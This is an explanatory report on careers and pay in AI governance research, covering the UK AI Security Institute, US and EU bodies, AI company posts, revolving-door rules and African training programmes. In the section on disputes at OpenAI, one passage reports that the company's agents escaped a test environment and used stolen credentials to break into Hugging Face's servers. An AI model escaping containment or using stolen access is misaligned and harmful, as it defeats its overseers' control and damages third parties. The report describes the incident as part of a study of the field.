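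A seconded researcher may also learn things that help her university. The Foreign Office deals with this through a register. Under FCDO's *SRF Guidance handling COI fellows* (2026), seconded research fellows must declare their university, their collaborators and any grant they won before arriving. They must also declare programmes that their university has with the Foreign Office or is bidding for, even if they have no part in them. UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* requires secondees to EPSRC, a research council, to declare their interests every year and bars them from using confidential information from the secondment in their other job. A similar rule at the institute would be a serious constraint. Some of the institute's most interesting evidence comes from unreleased models, so a researcher might return to her university knowing a lot that she can't publish.

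#### The American equivalent

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and eligible non-profits. An assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more. The researcher can stay on the home employer's payroll or take a temporary federal appointment. The two organisations negotiate how much of the salary the agency pays, which can be all, some or none.

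The Act is more flexible than the DSIT scheme in that it allows full-time work for much longer and lets the agency pay more than a civil servant would earn. However, it doesn't cover companies, while DSIT can take technology company staff through techUK. Excluding companies avoids one obvious conflict of interest, but Horizon's critics have shown that non-profit employers can also raise questions about who is ultimately paying. Borrowed staff must follow federal conflict-of-interest law while they serve.

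### The American and European bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, does similar testing to the British institute. Their top salaries are also similar, with the institute paying up to £145,000 (about $196,000) and the standard federal pay scale ending just below $200,000. Leading AI companies can offer far more.

Citizenship rules are a bigger difference. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, so American agencies usually can't hire the many foreign researchers who already live in the country. The British institute can recruit foreign researchers for technical work. It also has its own way to avoid slow hiring, which is still a problem in US federal recruitment, as the US Tech Force found.

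The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which normally requires its staff to be citizens of an EU country. That rules out British and American specialists, as well as most people trained in the two cities where GovAI runs its fellowships. The office had 50 staff in September 2025, but those who supervise companies' compliance with European law have less time for research.

### Grants to outside researchers

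The institute also funds researchers outside its staff, and reports more than £15 million in grant funding. One early programme made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for work on protecting "societal systems and critical infrastructure", according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. Those grants totalled at most £4 million. A grant of the full £200,000 could have paid for two GovAI Research Scholars for a year.

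The institute hasn't published the share that goes to governance, and readers can't infer it from the programme's societal theme because the grants also fund technical work. One of the 20 grants went to Adel Bibi, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, to study the safety of AI agents that operate computers. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, supports research on testing whether AI systems resist misuse and remain under human oversight (techUK, 2025). The institute's early academic partnerships were technical as well. Its *Academic engagement* page gives three examples, one on reducing deception by models and two on making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

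A legal scholar who studies liability would probably do better with a philanthropic funder, but someone who studies how hospitals or power companies can adopt AI safely could reasonably apply to the institute.

### Is a government job more secure?

People often recommend public employment as the stable alternative to living on grants. The institute's history gives that claim mixed support.

The UK AI Security Institute has grown under three prime ministers, whereas the Trump administration closed the US Presidential Management Fellows Program within weeks of taking office. Like GovAI, the institute has one main funder, but that funder, the UK government, has to defend its decisions in Parliament.

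The institute's priorities and its place in government have been less steady. In February 2025 the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to a parliamentary committee that changing "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). A researcher who studies AI and employment law would have had little reason to apply after that. Four months later the American government also dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

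Kyle lost the job that September. In summer 2026, Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports a warning from Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, that any such reorganisation would take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". The institute may gain from being closer to the prime minister, but its agenda may also change faster when a new prime minister takes office.

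The institute's leadership has also changed quickly. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within DSIT in 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By the end of November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had given up her full-time roles in September for personal reasons, but stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

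The institute doesn't publish a turnover rate, and senior departures are weak evidence about other staff because they are more likely to make the news and some were promotions. But a junior researcher on a two-year contract could easily see three directors and a change of department before it ended. For someone hired by exception, the job is about as secure as one at a think tank, and the pension is better.

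### New researchers or the same ones in a new building

Critics of public hiring also worry that if the institute recruits from a field of a few hundred people, it may add staff without enlarging the field.

Suppose the institute hires ten governance researchers, six from think tanks and universities and four from other kinds of work. The field gains only four people at first, so counting all ten hires overstates what the institute has immediately added. The gain rises to ten if the six previous employers replace the people they lost with newcomers to the field, but stays at four if they leave the posts empty.

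When the institute hires junior researchers, it probably expands the field by opening vacancies for newcomers. Employers should be able to fill these easily, since many people finish a fellowship each year without a lasting post. Senior researchers are harder to replace. If the institute hires one of the ten or so people in longer-term research posts at GovAI, GovAI loses a supervisor whom no recent fellow can replace. The institute can often pay such a person more, at least in a technical post.

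Its early leaders were mostly people who already worked on AI. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist and has since left that post, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the research director Chris Summerfield had worked at Oxford and DeepMind. Irving gives his reasons for joining in *Why I joined AISI*, where he describes coordination as "important and under-resourced". His move gave ministers someone who knew from working at AI companies how they build and test their models. That has value even though it didn't add to the number of safety researchers, and a company can more easily pay for a replacement than a think tank can.

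As the institute grew from 30 to 100 technical staff, it must have hired some people who were new to the subject. It is impossible to tell how many without knowing where they worked before. The institute could publish that information as totals, without naming anyone.

People also leave the institute. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founding members, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. He told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that he designs programmes there and mentors AI safety researchers in the UK and the US. He would count as a loss in a government retention figure, but he now does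 the job that the field finds hardest to fill.

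## Governance research inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all hired people from GovAI. Companies can offer researchers higher pay and information that outsiders never see, but they have a financial interest in what the research finds.

### Posts and pay

In early 2026 Anthropic combined three of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The teams test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use them, and track AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the initial staff at about 30. That is slightly more than GovAI's research staff, but the 30 include machine learning engineers as well as economists and social scientists.

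Many questions in the institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published in May, would suit a think tank. Examples include what emergency hotlines governments and companies would need in an AI crisis, and whether naval law on abandoned ships offers a model for AI agents that no human supervises. Anthropic's separate Public Policy team offers less room for open-ended research because it covers subjects, such as export controls, on which the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives".

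OpenAI's research jobs in this area are mainly for economists. OpenAI asks applicants for its *Economist* role, listed under Finance on its careers page, to have a doctorate and three to five years' experience. The advertised work includes academic papers as well as briefings.

Google DeepMind advertised at least five governance posts in summer 2026. *Researcher, Frontier Strategy and Governance, DeepMind* (2026) requires a doctorate in computer science or a related field, or equivalent experience. A lawyer or political scientist has a better chance with *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026), a London post on how society might change after AI reaches human level. For that post, the company accepts doctorates in law, politics, philosophy and sociology, but also asks for two years of AI research.

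The pay figures below are also based on Anthropic's *Research Economist, Economic Research*, Google DeepMind's *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* (2026) and Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

| Post | Base pay | Extras in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research economist, San Francisco | $300,000–$405,000 | |
| Anthropic Institute, analyst, San Francisco | $295,000–$345,000 | |
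| Anthropic, regional research economist, London | £180,000–£190,000 | |
| OpenAI, economist, San Francisco | $266,000–$385,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, research strategist | $252,000–$275,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind, risk modelling and governance scientist | $207,000–$300,000 | 20% target bonus, equity |
| Google DeepMind, governance researcher | $156,000–$228,000 | 15% target bonus, equity |

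Economists gain the most pay by joining a company. Anthropic's London economist earns at least £35,000 more than anyone on the AI Security Institute's technical pay scale. The gap is smaller for the Google DeepMind governance researcher, whose base pay overlaps with the $134,500 to $170,000 that GovAI offers Research Fellows in Washington. But with the target bonus, even the lowest-paid person in the DeepMind post would get about $179,000, excluding equity.

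### Fellowships for outsiders

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, more than twice GovAI's rate in either country. In 2026 Anthropic opened an economics and policy track, with Clark among the possible mentors (Anthropic, 2026). It is one of five tracks for the cohort starting in January 2027 (USC Viterbi, 2026). Anthropic doesn't publish the number of places on each track. Applicants need strong Python programming, which rules out most lawyers, but they don't need a doctorate or publications.

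The OpenAI Safety Fellowship began as a pilot in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) invited social scientists to apply and listed ethics as a priority, but most of the fellowship's other priorities, such as robustness and the oversight of AI agents, are technical.

Google has two programmes for students. One hires them onto Google's own research projects for 12 to 24 weeks, according to Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, which names no governance track. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026) is open to economists with some computer science experience, but says the post can't lead directly to a permanent job. In the other programme, public interest organisations in Washington choose and supervise the fellows and Google provides the money, according to Google's *U.S. Public Policy Fellowship FAQ*.

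| | Anthropic, economics and policy track | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Google student researcher | Google Public Policy Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Just under five months | 12–24 weeks | June to August |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | $118,000–$157,000 a year, pro rata, for doctoral students | $12,000 full-time |
| Open to | People with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | Outside researchers and practitioners | Enrolled students | Students in any subject |
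| Room for governance | Whole track | Some topics | No track named | Internet and technology policy |

The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships don't give outsiders the access that makes a company job unusual. Anthropic's fellows mostly work with public tools and openly available models, and OpenAI's have no access to internal systems. Fellows at both companies get a mentor who works there, and between 25% and 50% of fellows in Anthropic's earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. Those cohorts were in an AI safety research programme, so the rate may be different for people studying economics and policy.

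#### Grants to people who stay outside

Some academics can get company data without leaving their universities. OpenAI (2026) offers projects in its Economic Research Exchange access to approved data on how people use its products, along with $25,000 per project and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. A twelve-month project would bring in $115,000. The first cohort has 14 projects, led by economists at universities such as Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley.

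OpenAI also funds policy research at other organisations. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million for 14 six-month projects, or about $71,000 each, chosen from more than 400 responses. One recipient, the Institute for Security and Technology, will study how companies and governments should respond if an AI system begins improving itself uncontrollably. Two months before the announcement, the institute had published Khan's review of OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. Nothing suggests that the review and the grant affected each other, but the institute should tell readers about the grant if it reviews another OpenAI proposal.

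### What a company post adds

Outside economists studying which occupations use AI have to rely on surveys or whatever companies publish. Anthropic's economists can analyse millions of conversations through Clio, a system that protects users' privacy, and they publish some of the results in the Anthropic Economic Index. These data are more detailed than any survey could be, but they still need checking against outside sources because one company's users aren't typical of all workers.

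Company researchers can also study unreleased models and unannounced decisions. Anthropic's current advertisement for a research economist lists helping the company evaluate the economic consequences of its own computing, product and pricing decisions as part of the job. What appears to be an earlier version offered about 8% less pay and didn't mention this task. An economist could learn a lot from such work, though much of it would probably be too commercially sensitive to publish.

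The work may also have more influence. Google DeepMind's risk modelling and governance scientist writes safety reports and helps update the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. Under the new Illinois law, whoever drafts a company's safety promises also helps decide what its auditors will look for. Few think-tank researchers could do the same.

Anthropic expects its institute to shape company decisions and to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company working in humanity's long-term interest. Its examples include publishing data it would otherwise have kept private and changing how it releases technology because of cyber threats. Both probably have drawbacks for the company, which suggests the institute's influence is real, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of it.

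### What the company controls

Anthropic looks for policy fellows who can "take direction and contribute to team priorities" rather than bring a fixed research agenda. These fellows have less freedom than those on GovAI's research track. OpenAI likewise judges proposals for its Exchange partly on how well they fit its priority questions. Some of these questions are uncomfortable for an AI company, such as who is failing to benefit from AI and whether AI is concentrating markets. But a labour economist whose question isn't among them would have to look for data elsewhere.

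Companies can also influence what happens to the results. Researchers in the Exchange control their study design and analysis, but they sign a non-disclosure agreement and coordinate publication with OpenAI. OpenAI's review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Privacy checks are normal for research using confidential data, but "appropriate context" is much vaguer and could mean anything from adding a footnote to softening a conclusion. The request for proposals doesn't specify who decides if OpenAI and the researcher disagree, though the final contracts may.

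Other economists can't easily check a result based on data they aren't allowed to see. An employee who refuses an unreasonable change also has more to lose than a tenured professor, who can refuse and still have a job.

### Three disputes at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 after six years. He cited growing constraints on publishing and a wish to be an independent voice in policy discussions, according to McKay's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team and moved its staff elsewhere in the company. The team's economic researchers moved under the chief economist. Brundage remained in the field and later led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*.

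Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what it could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. WIRED first reported the story that December, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises it. At least one other member of the team had also left. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, but Cunningham was writing to colleagues who could judge whether he was exaggerating. A copy of a paper that OpenAI had blocked would be stronger evidence.

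The third dispute began in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

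Chan (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

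Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly when the information embarrasses it. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the policy. The three worked on safety rather than governance, but governance researchers also need to talk to evaluators, officials and other companies. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably have fewer conversations, which is the chilling effect the three feared.

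#### How far the cases generalise

All three disputes happened at OpenAI and became public because people left or lost their jobs. The press rarely reports when a company publishes an awkward finding without complaint, or when a researcher quietly drops a project because a manager might dislike it. The cases therefore can't show how often companies interfere with research, or whether OpenAI is better or worse than Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They do show that limits on publication helped drive out two experienced researchers, and that a company can dismiss staff over their handling of information without publicly explaining what they did.

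A better measure would be how many of the studies a company starts are later published. OpenAI has made this possible for the Exchange's 14 projects by naming the people behind them. The longest project should take about a year, so by the end of 2027 anyone could look up which projects had produced a paper and ask the people behind the rest why theirs hadn't. Companies could make the same check possible for their own staff's research by registering studies before the results are known, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

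### Academics who leave for industry

Two older studies examine what happens when companies recruit AI researchers from universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracks researchers' careers through their publications. It uses survival analysis to estimate how the chance of moving to industry at a given time, among researchers who hadn't yet moved, varied with their characteristics. Researchers were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, or if their papers attracted more citations.

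In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin studied how departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018 affected the students left behind. Students from the affected universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raise less money for them. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the students had learned less about AI. Start-ups are a poor guide to governance research, but a doctoral student in governance who loses a supervisor may well learn less too.

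Both studies describe computer scientists before ChatGPT's release, when AI companies hired few people to study AI's effects on society. The more recent Becker Friedman Institute study doesn't separate out governance researchers either.

Some academics now joining these companies keep their university posts. Anton Korinek leads work on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic while on leave from the University of Virginia. OpenAI has three part-time "economists in residence", who are professors at Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, and three visiting doctoral students. These arrangements make it easier to return to academia, and the part-timers can keep teaching. But readers can easily mistake someone on a company's payroll for an independent academic if the person doesn't disclose the tie.

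Companies also recruit from each other. Zoë Hitzig studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI before joining the Anthropic Institute. Her move may have benefited Anthropic, but it did not increase the number of people working in the field.

### Moving between companies and government

Officials may favour an AI company they used to work for, or be lenient with one they hope to join. In the United States, the rules on these conflicts of interest mostly limit what people can work on and whom they can contact, rather than which jobs they can take.

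For a year after joining the federal government, officials should generally stay out of specific matters, such as contracts and investigations, that involve their former employer, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 208) also bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. An OpenAI researcher who joined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation while still holding shares would have to sell them, get a waiver or avoid the relevant work. Shares that don't trade publicly are difficult to sell, and a researcher who can't work on OpenAI's models is much less useful to an office that tests them.

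Section 207 covers people who leave government for companies. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency. But former officials can generally join a company at once and advise it behind the scenes, as long as someone else communicates with the government. This loophole matters because companies value inside knowledge and contacts. In its job posting *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind*, for example, Google DeepMind says it prefers applicants with a "high-trust network" that includes senior government officials.

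Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, departing civil servants may need permission for an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or restrict lobbying for up to two years. The rules also cover people below the senior grades if they have seen commercially sensitive information about their new employer's competitors. This could easily apply to a researcher at the AI Security Institute who has tested several companies' unreleased models and then takes a job with one of them.

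Stricter rules would protect the institute's independence but make it harder to recruit people from AI companies, such as Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving. A researcher who expects to spend six months without pay after leaving government may decide not to join. Paying people during the waiting period would solve much of that problem. At a salary of £105,000 a year, six months would cost £52,500 per person, which is small compared with the institute's £66 million budget.

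## The ILINA Program and training outside the main centres

Most organisations that pay for AI governance research are in or near Washington, London, Brussels and San Francisco, so a law graduate in Nairobi who wants to do this work has few local employers. Kenya's AI community mostly applies existing tools to problems in healthcare, agriculture and conservation, according to the International Science Council (2026). *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) found that development dominates AI policy across Africa and that safety gets uneven attention. Governments with these priorities have little reason to hire the specialists in catastrophic risk that the ILINA Program trains.

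### The Junior Research Fellowship

ILINA has run a seminar and a research fellowship for young Africans since about 2022. Its coordinator is Cecil Abungu, the lawyer who received two of Open Philanthropy's career grants. He studied law at Strathmore in Nairobi and at Harvard, and runs ILINA while working on a doctorate at Cambridge, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Cecil Abungu*.

The 2026 fellowship was open to recent African graduates and to students finishing a first degree by August. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing with an AI-generated summary, describes a governance track for people from the social sciences and humanities and a technical track for people who can program. Fellows attend weekly seminars from April to June, then spend at least 20 hours a week on a project from August to November. They work remotely, with a mentor and occasional in-person meetings.

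Fellows receive $5,000. Counting only the project months, that is equivalent to about $30,000 a year for full-time work, compared with about $70,000 at GovAI in London. Pay was $3,500 in 2024, but the project was shorter (ILINA Program, 2024), so the hourly rate has hardly changed.

ILINA wants to pay much more. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asks donors for enough to give each fellow $12,000, plus travel to conferences and shared workspaces. That would be equivalent to about $72,000 a year, close to GovAI's London rate, and a fellow in Nairobi wouldn't have to pay London rent. Manifund, a website that channels donations to small projects, approved the request, but this doesn't confirm that fellows now get $12,000.

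ILINA also has research scholars. One of them, Jean Jeptoo, came from legal practice and studies how antitrust, labour law and whistleblower protection could make AI companies more accountable. According to AIWI's *Jean Jeptoo*, she is also a legal fellow there, working to protect company insiders who raise concerns about AI. Since she holds both posts at once, at least one is probably part-time. ILINA doesn't appear to have published the pay or length of its scholar posts, so applicants can't easily compare them with GovAI's twelve-month contract.

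#### What fellows study

The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects in seven areas. The first is African AI policymaking, where a fellow might turn data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for a ministry, or examine how American policy and geopolitics limit what African governments can do. Another is the influence of EU law. A country that borrows from the EU's AI Act may have far fewer inspectors than the EU, so a fellow could work out which provisions it should change. A third involves interviewing experts to identify harms in poorer countries that could happen only with the most advanced AI.

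The other four areas are less specific to a place: whistleblower protection, tests of how people could misuse AI, the regulation of AI agents, and legal doctrine, including liability. A typical question is what counts as a whistleblower's "reasonable belief" in a danger when experts disagree about the danger.

A fellow's choice of topic probably affects where they can work afterwards. A fellow who writes about liability can apply to institutes in several countries. One who writes about Kenyan policy will be more useful to Kenyan officials, but may find few organisations that can pay for a second paper.

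### Where alumni go

ILINA's 2024 announcement lists three programmes that alumni had joined: GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa. It gives no names or numbers. All three programmes are further training rather than lasting jobs. The last reflects ILINA's interest in animal welfare at the time. The later funding request adds, also without names, that ILINA has helped people get work at leading AI governance organisations.

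An alumnus who joins GovAI's fellowship now has to spend three months abroad. Jeptoo's profile doesn't include her location or whether she did the junior fellowship before becoming a scholar. Readers therefore can't tell from the public record how many alumni stay in Africa, work remotely for a foreign employer or emigrate. ILINA could settle this by publishing those three totals for each cohort a year after it finishes.

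One next step in Kenya is a three-month fellowship in cyber and data policy at CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University. It is open to postgraduates who are Kenyan citizens, permanent residents or otherwise authorised to work in the country. An ILINA alumnus could stay in Nairobi for it, but would be working on a somewhat different subject.

### Visas, pay and distance

GovAI sponsors visas for its London fellowship, but the GovAI and Horizon fellowships in Washington are open only to people who can already work in the United States. Most government jobs in Washington and Brussels require US or EU citizenship. Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans can apply for civil service posts in Britain because they are Commonwealth citizens, but they would still need permission to work and enough recent residence there to pass security checks.

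Remote jobs avoid some of these obstacles. In 2026 the Institute for Law & AI offered a one-year post as *(Senior) Research Scholar* with a salary of $100,000 to $175,000. The institute preferred staff to work from its Cambridge office, but it already had staff in many countries. Applicants needed expertise in EU law, which an ILINA fellow could start to build with a project on the AI Act. Even the minimum salary is more than three times the current ILINA stipend, annualised, so a local institute would struggle to keep anyone who got such an offer.

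A researcher paid remotely in Nairobi can meet the officials responsible for Kenya's AI strategy, but is still far from the governments with the most power over leading AI companies. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that African countries need to join international safety discussions because other participants won't volunteer crucial risk information to outsiders. They propose a permanent regional task force that would build on existing groups, including ILINA. Abungu runs ILINA, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the task force could employ some of the people ILINA trains.

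Another approach is to bring mentors to the fellows. Ten people completed a three-month fellowship in Cape Town in April 2026 under mentors from foreign institutions. It covered cooperative AI, only part of which concerns governance. In Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers present Cape Town as a cheaper alternative to British and American centres and an option for researchers who face restrictive visa rules. They put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, slightly less than GovAI's Washington stipend alone. The University of Cape Town was a partner, but much of the money came from abroad, including from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

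### When trained researchers leave

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe emigration mainly as a loss. Technology companies in richer countries offer pay and resources that local organisations can't match, and the departures further weaken local capacity. They cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, but that figure covers elite AI researchers worldwide, so it can't be used to estimate how many African governance researchers leave.

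The most serious loss is probably supervision. A programme can recruit new graduates every year, but if its best alumni always leave, it will never have enough experienced people to teach them.

Abungu's career supports the more optimistic view, since he studied in the United States and Britain and Kenya still gained a training programme. Researchers abroad also work with colleagues in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, most of them at African institutions. Four list a European university as their affiliation, including Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Both contributed to a 2024 Oxford paper on how poorer countries could take part in AI development and governance, with researchers such as Claire Dennis and Kayla Blomquist. Contacts like these can help a newcomer find a supervisor or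 a job.

But these examples are a biased sample, because emigrants who moved to London and stopped working on Africa don't appear in the author list of a paper about it. Abungu is particularly unusual, since few people start a training programme in the country they left.

How much harm emigration does also depends on what the graduate would have done at home. If nobody in Nairobi would have paid them to study AI governance, and they would have gone back to a law firm, Kenya has lost a lawyer but not an AI governance researcher. If a local institute had a vacancy it couldn't fill, Kenya has lost a researcher. The first case is probably more common for work on catastrophic risks, because so few local posts exist. If African institutes grow, it will become less common and emigration will do more harm.

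In Nigeria, AI Safety Hub NG plans to start groups at four to six universities in its first year. The groups would run courses and help students apply to programmes abroad, and the organisation wants to partner with MATS, IAPS, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. This should help talented students who have never heard of these programmes, but it won't create many research jobs in Nigeria. ILINA could still benefit from alumni who move abroad by paying them to mentor new fellows, which would be easy to arrange because the fellowship is already remote.

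### Proposals for local institutions

Okolo and Raji want governments in the "Global Majority" to create employers as well as train people. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They recommend that these governments set up AI policy centres at local universities, create fellowships for students and policymakers, and support local think tanks. Regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta would connect this work to international negotiations. Governments would also fund travel and local research, perhaps partly by issuing "AI development bonds".

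The chapter reviews existing research and policy documents, and contains no new survey, interviews or career data. It is most useful as a guide to which countries have AI policies. About 13 African countries had published AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and Nigeria and Kenya had bills before their legislatures. The chapter also reports that only 37% of people in Africa have internet access, compared with 67% worldwide, which matters for remote fellowships because they are of little use without a reliable connection.

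There is much less evidence for the proposals themselves. Okolo and Raji don't estimate what a centre or fellowship would cost, or compare the results of existing ones. They recommend Nairobi as an emerging centre of AI talent, but the list they refer to includes Johannesburg and Lagos, not Nairobi.

They also don't say which institutions should come first. If a government pays only for fellowships, many graduates will have to leave or change fields. Posts at a university centre or think tank could keep them, and might attract researchers back from abroad. If money is limited, a few five-year university posts would therefore be a better start than a large fellowship, provided experienced people can fill them.

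Okolo and Raji name AI Safety Asia and the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa as examples to follow, but give no outcome figures for either. Okolo co-wrote a report with AI Safety Asia, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025).

### The Global Center on AI Governance

The South African centre started in 2024 and has a team of 13. It is more like a conventional research institute than ILINA is, and it focuses on human rights and inequality rather than catastrophic risks. The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 45 publications for its second year. One was based on a survey that few institutes in London or Washington would have had a reason to run. In its 3,095 interviews with South Africans, about two-thirds of respondents had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means.

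The centre teaches certificate courses with three South African universities. One lasts a week and covers human rights, another lasts five weeks and covers ethics and policy, and a third consists of ten lectures on the economics of AI. The centre reports that it has trained more than 150 researchers, policymakers and innovators. More than 1,000 people registered for a free online course planned for 200. These figures show strong demand, but the centre doesn't report how many people finished the online course or how many trainees went on to research jobs.

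More than 1,000 people also applied to collect or check data for the centre's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which compares how countries govern AI. The centre chose about 150. They gain practical research experience without having to move, but they work on a single project and do not hold lasting posts.

The centre is setting up an African hub on AI safety with the University of Cape Town, and the hub plans to offer an honours course. Such a course could give students more time with a supervisor than a short certificate does. The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets a target of training at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries. For people further along, Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes three-month fellowships for four researchers who hold or are studying for a doctorate at a Southern African university.

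The centre still depends on rich countries. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British Foreign Office fund its two flagship projects and the Cape Town hub. Google supported the first run of the economics course and partnered with the centre to train African data protection authorities, which may have to investigate Google. The centre describes itself as independent, and the partnership doesn't prove otherwise, but trainees should know who helped pay for their course. African public funding would reduce both problems, which is a good argument for Okolo and Raji's proposal that governments invest in local research.

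### Teaching officials who already have jobs

AI Safety Asia, also founded in 2024, avoids the shortage of research posts by training people who already work in government. Its pilot, AISA Scholars, is a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff in Southeast Asia, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. Officials who take part have paid jobs to return to and already work close to local decision-making.

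CIPIT runs a similar fellowship in Nairobi for policymakers, regulators and other officials. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026) reports that two cohorts had finished by January 2026. The fellowship's graduates could become the readers, and perhaps the employers, that ILINA's researchers lack.

Neither organisation appears to have published results beyond the number of cohorts. In its Manifund request for $60,000 to hold a ministerial session at an AI summit in India, AI Safety Asia set clear goals for the session, including at least one proposal backed by a senior official, but gave no comparable measure for its training. A placement rate would be meaningless for people who already have jobs. AI Safety Asia could instead ask participants and unsuccessful finalists, a year after the training, which AI policies they had worked on and what research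 they had used.
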